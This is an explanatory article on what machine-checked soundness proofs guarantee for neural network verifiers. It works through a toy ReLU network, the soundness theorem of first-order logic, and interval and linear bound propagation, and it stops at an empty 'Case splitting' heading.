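# What machine-checked soundness proofs establish about verified learned systems

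## The parts of a verification claim

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated range. The proofs are usually far too long for a person to write out, so researchers build programs that search for them. Those programs are complicated and can contain mistakes. Some groups therefore use software that checks each step of an argument to prove that a verification program, or a smaller program that rechecks its answers, never wrongly approves a network. This is called a soundness proof. The name comes from mathematical logic, where a soundness theorem states that whatever a formal system proves from some premises is true wherever those premises are true.

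The usual argument for proof is that it covers every input in a region. A test covers only one input, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out. Even a network that takes just two real numbers between 0 and 1 has infinitely many possible inputs, so tests cannot cover them all.

### The network and its specification

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, often adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. Training on examples sets the weights, and an engineer can rarely tell from reading them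 what the network will do.

Applying ReLU between the weighted sums keeps the network from reducing to a single weighted sum. Each neuron is either on and passes its sum along, or off and passes 0. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula, and verification is difficult largely because there are so many patterns.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, use a network small enough to work through on paper. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons in the middle and one output, y:

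v1 = ReLU(2·x1 + x2)

v2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = 2·v2 − v1

At the input (0, 1), the sum for v1 is 2·0 + 1 = 1 and the sum for v2 is 1 − 0 = 1. Both are positive, so ReLU changes neither, and y = 2·1 − 1 = 1. At (1, 0), the sum for v1 is 2 and the sum for v2 is −1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so y = 0 − 2 = −2.

A specification is the formal statement of what the network must do. It normally consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write this as "for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P describes the inputs of interest and Q describes the acceptable outputs. For the toy network, P is the condition that x1 and x2 both lie in [0, 1], and Q is the condition that y does not lie in [4, 5].

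Verification tools tend to search for an input that violates the claim. Desmartin and colleagues ask whether some input in the square makes y fall between 4 and 5, which they treat as an error. The desired result is therefore "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such input exists. VNN-LIB, the common language for specifications, works the same way. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a query as a list of constraints on input and output variables, which for the toy network would be 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and 4 ≤ y ≤ 5. The network itself is stored in a separate file, usually in the ONNX exchange format.

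Local robustness is the property that researchers study most. A classifier, which is a network that sorts inputs into classes, is locally robust at a reference input if it assigns the same class to every input within a distance ε of that reference input. The number ε (epsilon) is the maximum size of the perturbation, so a larger ε makes a stronger claim. For an image, a small ε might allow each pixel to become slightly lighter or darker.

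The toy network can serve as a classifier too, if its label is "positive" whenever y is greater than 0. At the reference input (0, 1) the output is 1, so the label is "positive". Now let each coordinate move by at most ε inside the square. As long as x2 is at least as large as x1, both neurons are on and the three equations reduce to one:

y = 2·(x2 − x1) − (2·x1 + x2) = x2 − 4·x1

The worst case raises x1 to ε and lowers x2 to 1 − ε, which gives y = 1 − 5ε. So the label stays the same under every perturbation with ε below 0.2. At ε = 0.2 it fails at (0.2, 0.8), where y = 0. This calculation is the kind of proof that verification programs search for, since it covers infinitely many inputs in one step.

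Local robustness is a claim only about inputs near one particular input. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts it with global robustness, which relates several runs of the network to one another and cannot be expressed as a condition on a single output.

### Verifiers, certificates and proof assistants

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as a function that returns 1 if it has proved robustness, −1 if it has found a counterexample, and 0 if it has done neither. A complete verifier never returns 0. In practice, verifiers also have a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a task in the field's annual contest as a network, a specification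 and a time limit, and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing for the task.

Of the two definite answers, a claimed violation is easier to check than "holds". If a verifier claims that the toy network violates its specification at (0, 1), anyone can compute the output there, y = 1, and reject the claim. The answer "holds" comes with no single input to try. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. They also note that proving there is no violation is more complicated than showing that there is one.

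Some verifiers therefore output a certificate along with the answer "holds". A certificate is data that a simpler program, the certificate checker, can use to confirm the answer without repeating the search. Desmartin and colleagues give the example of the verifier Marabou, a large library for several platforms, which they consider nearly infeasible to verify directly. Checking its certificates is a much smaller job. This approach helps only if the checker is far simpler than the verifier, because someone still has to establish that the checker is correct.

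Researchers do this with a proof assistant, which is software for writing definitions and proofs and checking them. Examples are Lean, Rocq, Isabelle, Agda and Imandra. The kernel is the part that checks every inference, and everything else depends on it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean for its work on networks partly because Lean's trusted kernel is small. A mistake elsewhere in a proof assistant, such as in a routine that suggests proof steps, may produce a faulty proof, but the kernel should still reject it. The trusted base of a guarantee, which includes the kernel and usually much more, is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct.

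### Three uses of the word "sound"

Philosophers apply the word "sound" to arguments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. The encyclopedia's example is an argument that all toasters are made of gold, that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and that all toasters are therefore time-travel devices. This argument is valid but unsound because its premises are false.

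Logicians use "sound" to describe a whole logic. A derivation is a finite list of formulas, each of which is a premise, an axiom, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier formulas. An interpretation supplies a domain of objects and meanings for the symbols, so that each sentence is either true or false. A logic is sound if every sentence derivable from some premises is true in every interpretation in which those premises are true. The premises need not actually be true, so a derivation in a sound logic can still reach a false conclusion from false premises.

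Computer scientists borrowed the word "soundness" for programs that analyse other programs. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, trace it from logic to optimizing compilers, where it means that the compiler preserves what a program does, and then to bug finders, where it means that the tool detects every error of a certain class. The soundness of a verifier is close to that last use. Whenever a sound verifier answers "holds", the property is true of the formal model it received, the mathematical object that stands for the network. Soundness doesn't require the verifier to settle every question, so one that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. It would lack completeness, the converse property. The contest that Ladner and colleagues describe treats unsoundness as the worse failing, giving 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown"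 and −150 for a wrong answer.

A machine-checked theorem can establish that a logic is sound, and it can establish that a verifier is sound. It cannot by itself make an argument about a running machine sound in the philosophers' sense. Consider this one:

- Every input that reaches the toy network lies in the unit square.
- On every input in the unit square, the network's output lies outside [4, 5].
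- Therefore the network's output never lies in [4, 5].

The argument is valid, and a verifier can prove the second premise of the three equations. The first premise depends on the sensors, wiring and other software in the machine. Even the second becomes a different kind of claim once "the network" means a program running on a chip. A soundness proof's value to the people who rely on a verified network depends on whether such premises are true of the running system.

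### The claim as a conditional

Suppose a checker has accepted a proof that the toy network meets its specification. Written out in full, what the proof supports is a conditional. If

1. the logic of the proof is sound,
2. the program that checked the proof or the certificate is correct,
3. the formal model matches the deployed network,
4. the specification expresses what its writers meant by "safe", and
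5. the assumptions about the world outside the network are true,

then the deployed system is safe in the sense its writers meant.

To illustrate the hypotheses, suppose the toy network's output y sets the opening of a valve, and openings between 4 and 5 flood a tank. Hypotheses 1 and 2 concern the proof and would be the same for any network. Hypothesis 3 requires the controller's software to compute what the three equations describe, although computers round numbers and the equations do not. Hypothesis 4 requires [4, 5] to be the right range to forbid. An output of 6 would satisfy the specification, but only the engineers can know whether it would also flood the tank. seL4, an operating-system project with machine-checked proofs, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Hypothesis 5 includes the premise that the inputs stay in the square.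 Desmartin and colleagues evaluate their network at (1, −1), where y = −1. The network returns an answer there as it does anywhere else, but the proof does not cover that point because it lies outside the square.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, defend this conditional reading for proofs about software in general. They define a proof as a deductive argument about a formal model of a system, and they conclude that a proof alone cannot establish a property of the deployed system. The claim that the formal model matches reality is empirical, and people support it by observation. They add that the model has to match reality only with respect to the property in question, which makes hypothesis 3 easier to meet than it looks. For example, a controller that returned 0.99 where the equations give 1 would depart from the formal model, but at that input the departure would not bring y into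 [4, 5].

Parts of the conditional can themselves be proved. A program that controls a valve, for example, might read a water level in metres, convert it into a number between 0 and 1, run the network and convert the result into a command. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof about such a program into three lemmas. The first states that the network has a certain property. The second states that any network with that property, placed between the two conversions, behaves correctly in terms of water levels and valve openings. The third states that any component that behaves this way makes the whole program meet its requirement. Only the first lemma involves the trained weights, and a neural network verifier handles it. The other two apply to any network or component that meets their conditions, so engineers can prove them once and keep them when they retrain. All three are still statements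 about mathematical functions, not about the physical valve.

A system may still be safe if a hypothesis turns out to be false. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. But the engineers lose their reason for confidence, and they have to find another one or repair the hypothesis.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives such a list for a real system, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. The proofs apply only if the hardware works as the formal model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and about 1,200 lines of code that start the system also have to be correct. *What the Proofs Assume* lists two further assumptions separately because they are of a different kind: that the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent, and that the prover checked this particular proof correctly.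 These correspond roughly to hypotheses 1 and 2, and the seL4 project considers them much less likely to cause trouble than the rest.

A sceptic can use such a list to decide what to examine. In a 2009 explanation for readers outside the field, quoted by Murray and van Oorschot, Klein said that the seL4 proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and leaves the remaining parts for people to examine. The theorem also takes effort to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal methods, reported that he needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

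The list can also change. On some processor architectures, the seL4 project no longer has to trust the compiler, which translates its C code into machine instructions, because automatic tools verify the compiler's output directly. The guarantee depends on those tools instead, and the project trusts two of them, Z3 and SONOLAR, less than the proof assistant it uses for the rest of the verification.

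## The soundness theorem of first-order logic and its proof by induction

The first hypothesis in the conditional is that the proof's logic is sound. Mathematicians have proved this for first-order logic, the standard formal language for claims about all or some of the objects in a domain, and the proof is short enough to follow in full. According to *First-Order Predicate Logic*, a chapter of lecture notes, most mathematical reasoning fits into this language. Proof assistants such as Isabelle use richer logics, but their soundness proofs can follow the same plan.

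The theorem is:

If a sentence is derivable from a set of premises, then it is true in every interpretation in which all the premises are true.

The "if" part concerns only the arrangement of symbols. LibreTexts' *Soundness*, a textbook section by Christopher Leary and Lars Kristiansen, requires that an algorithm can decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A program can therefore check a derivation without using the symbols' meanings. The "then" part concerns truth, which depends on what the symbols stand for. The Open Logic Project's *First-order Logic* points out that the two parts seem unrelated, and connecting them takes a mathematical proof.

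### Truth under an assignment

The language has variables (x, y, z), constants such as a, predicate symbols such as R and S, and three logical symbols: ¬ for "not", → for "if ... then" and ∀ for "for all". A term is a variable or a constant. The simplest formulas apply a predicate symbol to terms, as in R(a), and longer ones have the form ¬A, A → B or ∀x A. The formula ∃x A, "there is an x such that A", abbreviates ¬∀x ¬A.

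An interpretation consists of a non-empty domain, an object in the domain for each constant, and a set of objects for each predicate symbol (or a set of pairs, if the symbol takes two terms). The toy network provides an example:

- The domain contains all pairs of real numbers.
- R is true of the pairs in the unit square, which is the region of allowed inputs.
- S is true of the pairs for which the network's output lies outside [4, 5], so S stands for "gives a safe output".
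- The constant a names the pair (1, 0).

In this interpretation S(a) is true, because the output at (1, 0) is −2. The formula S(x) is neither true nor false, because x does not name anything. Logicians call x free in S(x) and bound in ∀x S(x), and they call a formula with no free variables a sentence.

To make sense of formulas with free variables, logicians use an assignment, which gives every variable an object from the domain. If g is an assignment and d an object, g[x := d] is the assignment that gives x the object d and otherwise agrees with g. These clauses define truth under g:

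- R(t) is true under g exactly when the object that t stands for is in the set for R.
- ¬A is true under g exactly when A is not.
- A → B is true under g unless A is true and B is false.
- ∀x A is true under g exactly when A is true under g[x := d] for every object d in the domain.

The last clause makes ∀x S(x) false in the toy interpretation. At (0, 4) both middle neurons have the value 4, so y = 2·4 − 4 = 4, which lies in the forbidden range. S(x) is therefore false under g[x := (0, 4)], whatever object g assigns to x. In general, only the values of a formula's free variables affect its truth. A sentence has no free variables, so it is true under every assignment or under none, and we can call it true or false in the interpretation without specifying an assignment.

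### A small proof system

The proof system below is adapted from *First-Order Predicate Logic*, which simplifies a calculus that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann presented in 1928. That text allows only sentences in a derivation, while this version also allows formulas with free variables. A4 can therefore replace x with a variable as well as a constant, so it needs a condition, and generalisation acts on variables instead of constants. A, B and C stand for any formulas, and A[t/x] is A with the term t replacing every free x.

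| Name | Axiom or rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | A → (B → A) | |
| A2 | (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)) | |
| A3 | (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A) | |
| A4 | ∀x A → A[t/x] | no quantifier in A binds a variable of t |
| A5 | ∀x (A → B) → (A → ∀x B) | x is not free in A |
| Modus ponens | from A and A → B, infer B | |
| Generalisation | from A, infer ∀x A | x is not free in any premise |

Suppose an engineer knows that every input in the region gives a safe output and that a is in the region. The derivation of "a gives a safe output" takes five lines:

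1. ∀x (R(x) → S(x)), a premise
2. R(a), a premise
3. ∀x (R(x) → S(x)) → (R(a) → S(a)), an instance of A4
4. R(a) → S(a), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 3
5. S(a), by modus ponens from lines 2 and 4

Line 1 is the sort of claim that a neural network verifier proves. It is true in the toy interpretation because x2 − x1 is at most 1 inside the unit square, so v2 is at most 1. Since v1 is never negative, y = 2·v2 − v1 is at most 2 and cannot reach 4. Line 2 is true because (1, 0) is a corner of the square. Line 3 is true because whatever holds of every pair holds of (1, 0). Line 4 is true because lines 1 and 3 are true, and line 5 is true because lines 2 and 4 are true.

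Now suppose that a refers to (0, 4) and the rest of the interpretation stays the same. Line 1 is still true, because it doesn't mention a. Line 2 is false, because (0, 4) lies outside the square. Line 3 is still true, and so is line 4, because an "if ... then" formula with a false first part is true. But line 5 is false, because the output is 4, and if a stands for the latest sensor reading, the tank floods. The derivation has not changed, and every step in it is still correct.

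The conclusion can also fail because the other premise is false. Suppose that *a* still names (0, 4), but *R* is true of all pairs with both coordinates between 0 and 5. Then line 2 is true, but line 1 is false because the larger square contains an input with an unsafe output.

### Why the induction hypothesis has to cover free variables

The proof uses induction on the length of the derivation, because there are infinitely many derivations and interpretations and nobody could check them one by one. The base case shows that premises and axioms are true, and the inductive step shows that each rule leads from true lines to a true line. No derivation can therefore contain a false line, since the base case and the step together rule out a first one. Soundness proofs for neural network verifiers use a similar induction over the layers of the network.

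The obvious hypothesis for the induction is that every line is true in the interpretation. It fails for a derivation as simple as this one, whose premises are that every input in the region gives a safe output and that every input is in the region:

1. ∀x (R(x) → S(x)), a premise
2. ∀x R(x), a premise
3. ∀x (R(x) → S(x)) → (R(x) → S(x)), an instance of A4
4. R(x) → S(x), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 3
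5. ∀x R(x) → R(x), an instance of A4
6. R(x), by modus ponens from lines 2 and 5
7. S(x), by modus ponens from lines 4 and 6
8. ∀x S(x), by generalisation from line 7

The premises and the conclusion are sentences, but x is free in all the lines between. It makes no sense to ask whether line 7 is true in an interpretation until x has a value, so the induction cannot pass through line 7 to reach line 8. The remedy is to prove something stronger:

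For every interpretation and every assignment g, if all the premises are true under g, then every line of the derivation is true under g.

The theorem is the special case in which the premises and the last line are sentences. *The Soundness Theorem for first-order logic*, a web supplement to the textbook *The Mathematics of Logic*, stresses that the induction hypothesis must cover all assignments and all sets of premises, because both change during the argument. The premises change because the supplement's proof system allows subproofs with their own assumptions.

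Other proofs avoid free variables by using constants. *Soundness Theorem*, a lecture from the University of Waterloo, adds a new constant for each variable and replaces the free variables in every line with these constants. *First-Order Predicate Logic* keeps free variables out of its derivations, and its generalisation rule turns a constant into a variable. Both proofs have to use other interpretations, in which the constant names a different object. The proof below changes the value of a variable for the same purpose.

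### The proof

Take any interpretation and any assignment g under which all the premises are true. If a line is a premise, it is true under g by assumption.

If a line is an instance of A1, A2 or A3, it is true whatever the truth values of its parts. For example, A → (B → A) could be false only if A were true and B → A were false, but B → A is false only when A is false. The same kind of check works for the other two.

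A4 requires the substitution lemma. Let d be the object that the term t stands for under g. The lemma states that A[t/x] is true under g exactly when A is true under g[x := d]. Writing a name for an object in place of x thus has the same effect as giving x that object as its value. For example, S(a) is true exactly when S(x) is true with (1, 0) as the value of x. Now suppose ∀x A is true under g. Then A is true whatever object x has as its value, so it is true under g[x := d]. By the lemma, A[t/x] is true under g.

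The proof of the lemma is a separate induction on how a formula is built from smaller ones. The simplest formulas follow from the first truth clause, and the cases for ¬ and → reduce to their parts. In the case of ∀y B, the value of t must stay fixed as the truth clause runs through all values of y, so A4 has a condition to prevent t from containing y. For example, suppose G(y, x) means "y is greater than x" for natural numbers. The sentence ∀x ∃y G(y, x) is true, because every number has a greater one. But replacing x with y in ∃y G(y, x) gives ∃y G(y, y), which means that some number is greater than itself, because the quantifier ∃y has captured the new y. *First-Order Predicate Logic* finds "nothing terribly exciting" in the soundness proof, but its version of this lemma, which it also uses for A4, takes up about a page.

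For A5, suppose that ∀x (A → B) and A are both true under g, and let d be any object. Then A → B is true under g[x := d]. A is also true under g[x := d], because x is not free in A and so changing its value does not affect A. Hence B is true under g[x := d]. Since d could be any object, ∀x B is true under g.

The remaining cases are the two inference rules. For modus ponens, if the earlier lines A and A → B are true under g, then B is true under g by the truth clause for →.

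For generalisation, suppose the line ∀x A comes from an earlier line A. Let d be any object. Because x is not free in any premise, the premises stay true when the assignment changes from g to g[x := d]. The induction hypothesis applies to every assignment that makes the premises true, so A is true under g[x := d]. Since this holds for every d, ∀x A is true under g. This is the only point in the proof where the hypothesis has to apply to an assignment other than g.

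### A false conclusion without the side condition

Suppose that the premise R(x) means "the pair of numbers x lies in the unit square" and that g gives x the value (1, 0), which makes R(x) true. Without the side condition, generalisation would let us derive ∀x R(x), which is false. The induction step would fail because g[x := (0, 4)] makes the premise false, so the induction hypothesis does not apply to that assignment.

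If all the premises are sentences, as they were in both derivations above, no variable is free in them and the condition is always met. It might then seem unnecessary. It becomes important when people reason from temporary assumptions ("suppose x is 0; then ..."), which many proof systems allow. In such a system, anyone who has derived B from a temporary assumption A may write A → B and drop the assumption. Basin, Wolff and Smaus, in *FOL*, a set of lecture slides, use this step to build a "proof" that every number is 0:

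1. x = 0, a temporary assumption
2. ∀x (x = 0), by generalisation from line 1
3. x = 0 → ∀x (x = 0), which drops the assumption
4. ∀x (x = 0 → ∀x (x = 0)), by generalisation from line 3
5. 0 = 0 → ∀x (x = 0), by writing 0 for x in line 4
6. 0 = 0, an axiom of equality
7. ∀x (x = 0), by modus ponens from lines 5 and 6

The only mistake is in line 2, where x is free in an assumption that is still open. The generalisation in line 4 is legitimate because no assumptions are open by then.

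The same trick works on the region of allowed inputs. The derivation now starts from the assumption R(x), has a instead of 0 in the fifth step, and uses the premise R(a) in place of 0 = 0. It derives "every input is in the region" from "a is in the region". Together with the verified premise that every input in the region gives a safe output, this would imply that every input gives a safe output, but (0, 4) is a counterexample.

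Textbooks differ in where they put the condition. LibreTexts counts a premise as true in an interpretation only if it is true under every assignment. The premise R(x) then means that everything is in R, so inferring ∀x R(x) from it is sound. LibreTexts instead puts the condition on the rule that infers B → ∀x A from B → A, which requires that x not be free in B. Without this condition, one could infer R(x) → ∀x R(x) from R(x) → R(x), which is always true. The inferred formula is false in the toy interpretation when x has the value (1, 0).

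### What follows from the theorem

Soundness implies that the system is consistent, meaning that no formula is derivable together with its negation. If both A and ¬A were derivable from no premises, both would be true in every interpretation under every assignment, which the truth clause for ¬ rules out. By the same argument, premises that are all true in at least one interpretation never lead to a contradiction.

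*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) uses this argument in a machine-checked consistency proof for higher-order logic, where "for all" can also range over properties and functions. The proof's interpretation contains one individual, two truth values and all the functions that can be built from these. This is enough to prove the basic logic consistent, but not to prove an axiom of infinity consistent, because such an axiom is false in every interpretation with finitely many individuals.

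Consistent premises may still be false of the system they are meant to describe. For example, ∀x S(x) is consistent because it is true in any interpretation where S holds of everything, but it is false of the toy network.

If an unsound rule is added, such as one that infers A from A → B and B, the proof fails only in the case for that rule. When A is false and B is true, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. In the toy interpretation, the rule would infer "(0, 6) is in the region" from "if (0, 6) is in the region, it gives a safe output" and "(0, 6) gives a safe output". Both premises are true because the output at (0, 6) is 6, but the conclusion is false because the point is outside the square.

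This one rule makes every formula derivable, including every contradiction. Let B be any axiom and A any formula. By A1, B → (A → B) is an axiom, so modus ponens gives A → B. The bad rule then gives A.

Some unsound rules are harder to notice because they never lead to a contradiction from no premises. For example, a rule that allows R(a) as a line in any derivation is unsound because R(a) is false in some interpretations, but it is consistent because R(a) is true in others. Searching for contradictions would not reveal the problem, even though the rule would let an engineer derive that a sensor reading is in range without checking the sensor.

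A LibreTexts exercise describes a mathematician who proves a formula from axioms about numbers and then finds that the formula is false for the ordinary natural numbers. If her proof is correct, the soundness theorem implies that at least one of her axioms is also false for those numbers. Engineers can reason the same way when a verified controller produces an unsafe output. If the proof is correct, either a premise is false for the controller or the symbols do not mean what the engineers thought they meant.

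The theorem doesn't help with either of these. It guarantees that S(a) is true wherever the two premises are true, but whether a physical sensor's reading lies in the unit square depends on the sensor. The theorem also covers all interpretations, and nothing in a derivation indicates which one its author had in mind. If an engineer types 40 and 50 instead of 4 and 5, S becomes true of the inputs whose output lies outside [40, 50]. With a as (1, 0), the premises and the conclusion are all true in this new interpretation, but the conclusion no longer has anything to do with flooding.

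### Completeness and the theory behind the proof

The completeness theorem is the converse of soundness: if a sentence is true in every interpretation in which the premises are true, then it is derivable from them. Kurt Gödel proved it for first-order logic in 1929. It is harder to prove than soundness because the proof has to show that a derivation exists for every consequence of the premises, and checking the axioms and rules one at a time does not show this. A common method starts from a sentence A that is not derivable from the premises. The premises together with ¬A are then consistent. Logicians enlarge this set until they can add nothing more without a contradiction, then use the symbols of the language to build an interpretation that makes the whole set true. A is false in that interpretation, so it is not a consequence of the premises.

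Deleting a rule can destroy completeness but not soundness. Without generalisation, the soundness proof has one fewer case, but ∀x S(x) can no longer be derived from "every input in the region gives a safe output" and "every input is in the region", although it is still true in every interpretation where both premises are true. Even in a complete system, there can be sentences where neither the sentence nor its negation is derivable. For example, neither R(a) nor ¬R(a) can be derived without premises, because each is false in some interpretation.

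*A Succinct Formalization of the Completeness of First-Order Logic* (Asta Halkjær From, 2022) proves both theorems in the Isabelle proof assistant, in under 700 lines, for a system much like the one above. *Teaching Higher-Order Logic Using Isabelle* (Lund and Villadsen, 2024) presents a system with four axioms and three rules, which they use in a university course. The system's generalisation rule checks that the constant is new to the formulas concerned, which corresponds to the side condition here.

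A soundness theorem can be stated in a proof assistant only if the formulas are data that other definitions can take apart. Lund and Villadsen also built a higher-order logic directly on Isabelle's basic framework, where definitions cannot access the structure of the formulas, and they could not prove that logic sound.

Whether on paper or in Isabelle, the proof takes place in a metatheory, the body of mathematics it assumes. This metatheory includes rules that the proof shows to be sound. For modus ponens, the argument is that if A → B is true and A is true, then B is true, which is itself a use of modus ponens. The dependence is explicit in From's definition of truth, which interprets the formal → as Isabelle's own implication and the formal ∀ as Isabelle's own "for all". Someone who doubted modus ponens would therefore have no reason to accept the proof.

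The proof still tests the formal system. If the system included unrestricted generalisation, we could not prove the induction case for that rule by ordinary mathematical reasoning. But the proof cannot support that ordinary reasoning, because it relies on it.

Benzmüller and Kirchner worked out how strong the metatheory must be for higher-order logic. Isabelle's standard logic, which has an axiom of infinity, can prove the consistency of a version without one. For the version with infinity and an axiom of choice, they had to add an assumption about a large universe of sets. They argue that Isabelle's standard logic cannot prove that version consistent on its own, because of Gödel's limit on what a theory can prove about its own consistency.

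## How a neural network verifier is proved sound

A neural network verifier is sound if, whenever it answers "holds", every allowed input gives an acceptable output. Many verifiers use bound propagation, which starts from the limits on the inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits that contain every value a neuron can take. Their soundness proof is similar to the one for first-order logic, which starts from true premises and shows that every rule leads from true lines to a true line.

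### Bounding rules for single operations

The simplest limits are intervals. The interval [l, u] contains every number from l to u. A bounding rule for an operation takes one interval for each input of the operation and returns an interval for the output. The rule is sound if it meets this condition:

Whenever every input lies in its interval, the output lies in the interval that the rule returns.

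The condition must hold for every possible input interval, because the verifier applies the rule to intervals it has computed itself. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) give an equivalent definition in terms of abstract interpretation, a general method of analysing programs by computing with sets of values instead of single values. They call a bounding rule an "abstract transformer".

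A network like the toy example needs two rules. The first is for a weighted sum, z = w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn + b, where each xi lies in [li, ui]. For the lower limit, the rule uses wi·li for each weight that is positive or zero and wi·ui for each negative weight, then adds these terms and b. For the upper limit, it swaps li and ui. The rule is sound because multiplying li ≤ xi ≤ ui by a weight that is positive or zero preserves the inequalities, and multiplying by a negative weight reverses them. Each term therefore lies between the two values the rule uses for it, and adding up the terms preserves the inequalities.

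The second rule is for ReLU. If z lies in [l, u], the rule returns [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. This is sound because max(z, 0) never decreases when z increases.

### Induction over the layers

The rest of the proof combines these rules by induction on the network's operations. For any input within the specification's limits, the coordinates lie in their intervals by assumption, which is the base case. If every value computed so far lies in its interval, the result of the next operation does too, because the operation uses only those values and its bounding rule is sound. By induction, the output also lies in its interval. The verifier returns "holds" only if the output interval contains no forbidden value, so when it returns "holds", every input within the limits has an acceptable output, which proves the theorem.

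The parts of the two soundness proofs correspond as follows:

| Logic | Verifier |
|---|---|
| An assignment that makes the premises true | An input within the specified limits |
| A line of the derivation | A neuron and its interval |
| The line is true | The neuron's value lies in its interval |
| A rule of inference | A bounding rule |
| The last line | The interval for the output |

Some networks have connections that skip layers, so that a neuron takes inputs from several earlier layers. The induction still works if the operations are ordered so that each one uses only earlier results. In TorchLean, George and colleagues store a network as a list of operations in this order. Exactly one operation defines each value, so that proofs can go by induction over the list.

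The logical theorem covers every interpretation of the symbols, while the verifier's theorem covers only the one in which the numbers are real numbers and +, · and max have their usual meanings.

As in the logic, one bad rule is enough to break the proof. Suppose a programmer forgets that a negative weight swaps the lower and upper limits. For x2 − x1, with both inputs in [0, 1], the faulty rule subtracts lower limit from lower limit and upper from upper, and returns [0, 0]. The verifier would then conclude that v2 is always 0 and that y = 2·v2 − v1 is never positive, even though y is 1 when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1.

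### The toy network with intervals

With the correct rules and both inputs in [0, 1], the verifier computes:

- 2·x1 + x2 lies in [0, 3], so v1 lies in [0, 3].
- x2 − x1 lies in [−1, 1], so v2 lies in [0, 1].
- y = 2·v2 − v1 lies in [2·0 − 3, 2·1 − 0], which is [−3, 2].

The interval [−3, 2] does not overlap the forbidden range [4, 5], so the verifier returns "holds". The verifier Marabou also begins this way. Desmartin and colleagues obtain the same limits for v1 and v2 when they set up Marabou's query for this network.

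The true maximum of y is 1. If x2 is at least x1, both neurons are on and y = x2 − 4·x1, which is at most 1. Otherwise v2 is 0 and y = −v1, which is at most 0. The claim "y is at most 1.5" is therefore true, but an interval verifier can't prove it because its upper limit for y is 2, so it has to return "unknown". Interval propagation is sound, but this example shows that it is not complete.

For y to reach 2, v2 would have to be 1 while v1 is 0. But v2 is 1 only at the input (0, 1), where v1 is also 1. Each of the two rules returns the smallest possible interval for its own operation, but combining them loses precision because the intervals for v1 and v2 don't record how the two neurons depend on the same inputs.

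### Linear bounds

Verifiers such as DeepPoly and CROWN keep some of that information. For each neuron they store two numbers, as before, and two linear formulas in terms of earlier neurons, one that is never greater than the neuron's value and one that is never less.

A weighted sum is already linear, so it can serve as both of its own formulas. ReLU needs more care. Suppose v = ReLU(z) and z lies in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, then v = z. If u is at most 0, then v = 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the verifier uses

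α·z ≤ v ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is any fixed number from 0 to 1. Researchers call this a linear relaxation of ReLU. The upper formula is the straight line that joins the graph of ReLU at z = l, where its height is 0, to the graph at z = u, where its height is u.

The proof of the upper bound has two cases. If z ≤ 0, then v = 0, and the right-hand side is not negative because z ≥ l. If z > 0, then v = z, and the bound becomes z ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l). Multiplying both sides by the positive number u − l gives z·u − z·l ≤ u·z − u·l, which simplifies to −l·z ≤ −l·u. Since −l is positive, this is equivalent to z ≤ u, which is true by assumption.

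The lower bound, α·z, is easier to prove. It is at most z when z is positive, and at most 0 when z is negative or zero.

In the toy network, x2 − x1 lies in [−1, 1], so l = −1 and u = 1, and the upper formula becomes

v2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2.

The sum for v1 is never negative in the unit square, so v1 = 2·x1 + x2 exactly. Therefore

y = 2·v2 − v1 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1) − (2·x1 + x2) = 1 − 3·x1.

Since x1 is at least 0, y is at most 1. This bound is the true maximum, and it proves the claim that interval propagation could not prove. The two x2 terms cancel because the verifier keeps them as variables until the end, while interval propagation replaces them with numbers in the first layer.

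The calculation is an example of back-substitution. To find an upper bound for y, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper formula and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower formula. No replacement can make the expression smaller, so it remains an upper bound after any number of steps. When only inputs are left, the verifier substitutes their bounds. It can also stop early and use the intervals of the neurons it has reached. Stopping early is faster and equally sound, but it usually gives a weaker bound. One variant of DeepPoly that Singh and colleagues examine stops after two layers.

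The same difference affects how much robustness a verifier can prove. As calculated earlier, the toy classifier keeps its label around (0, 1) for every ε below 0.2. Intervals give y a lower limit of 2·(1 − 2ε) − (1 + 2ε) = 1 − 6ε, which is positive only if ε is below about 0.167. Both neurons stay on, so linear bounds give 1 − 5ε and prove robustness for every ε below 0.2.

### Case splitting

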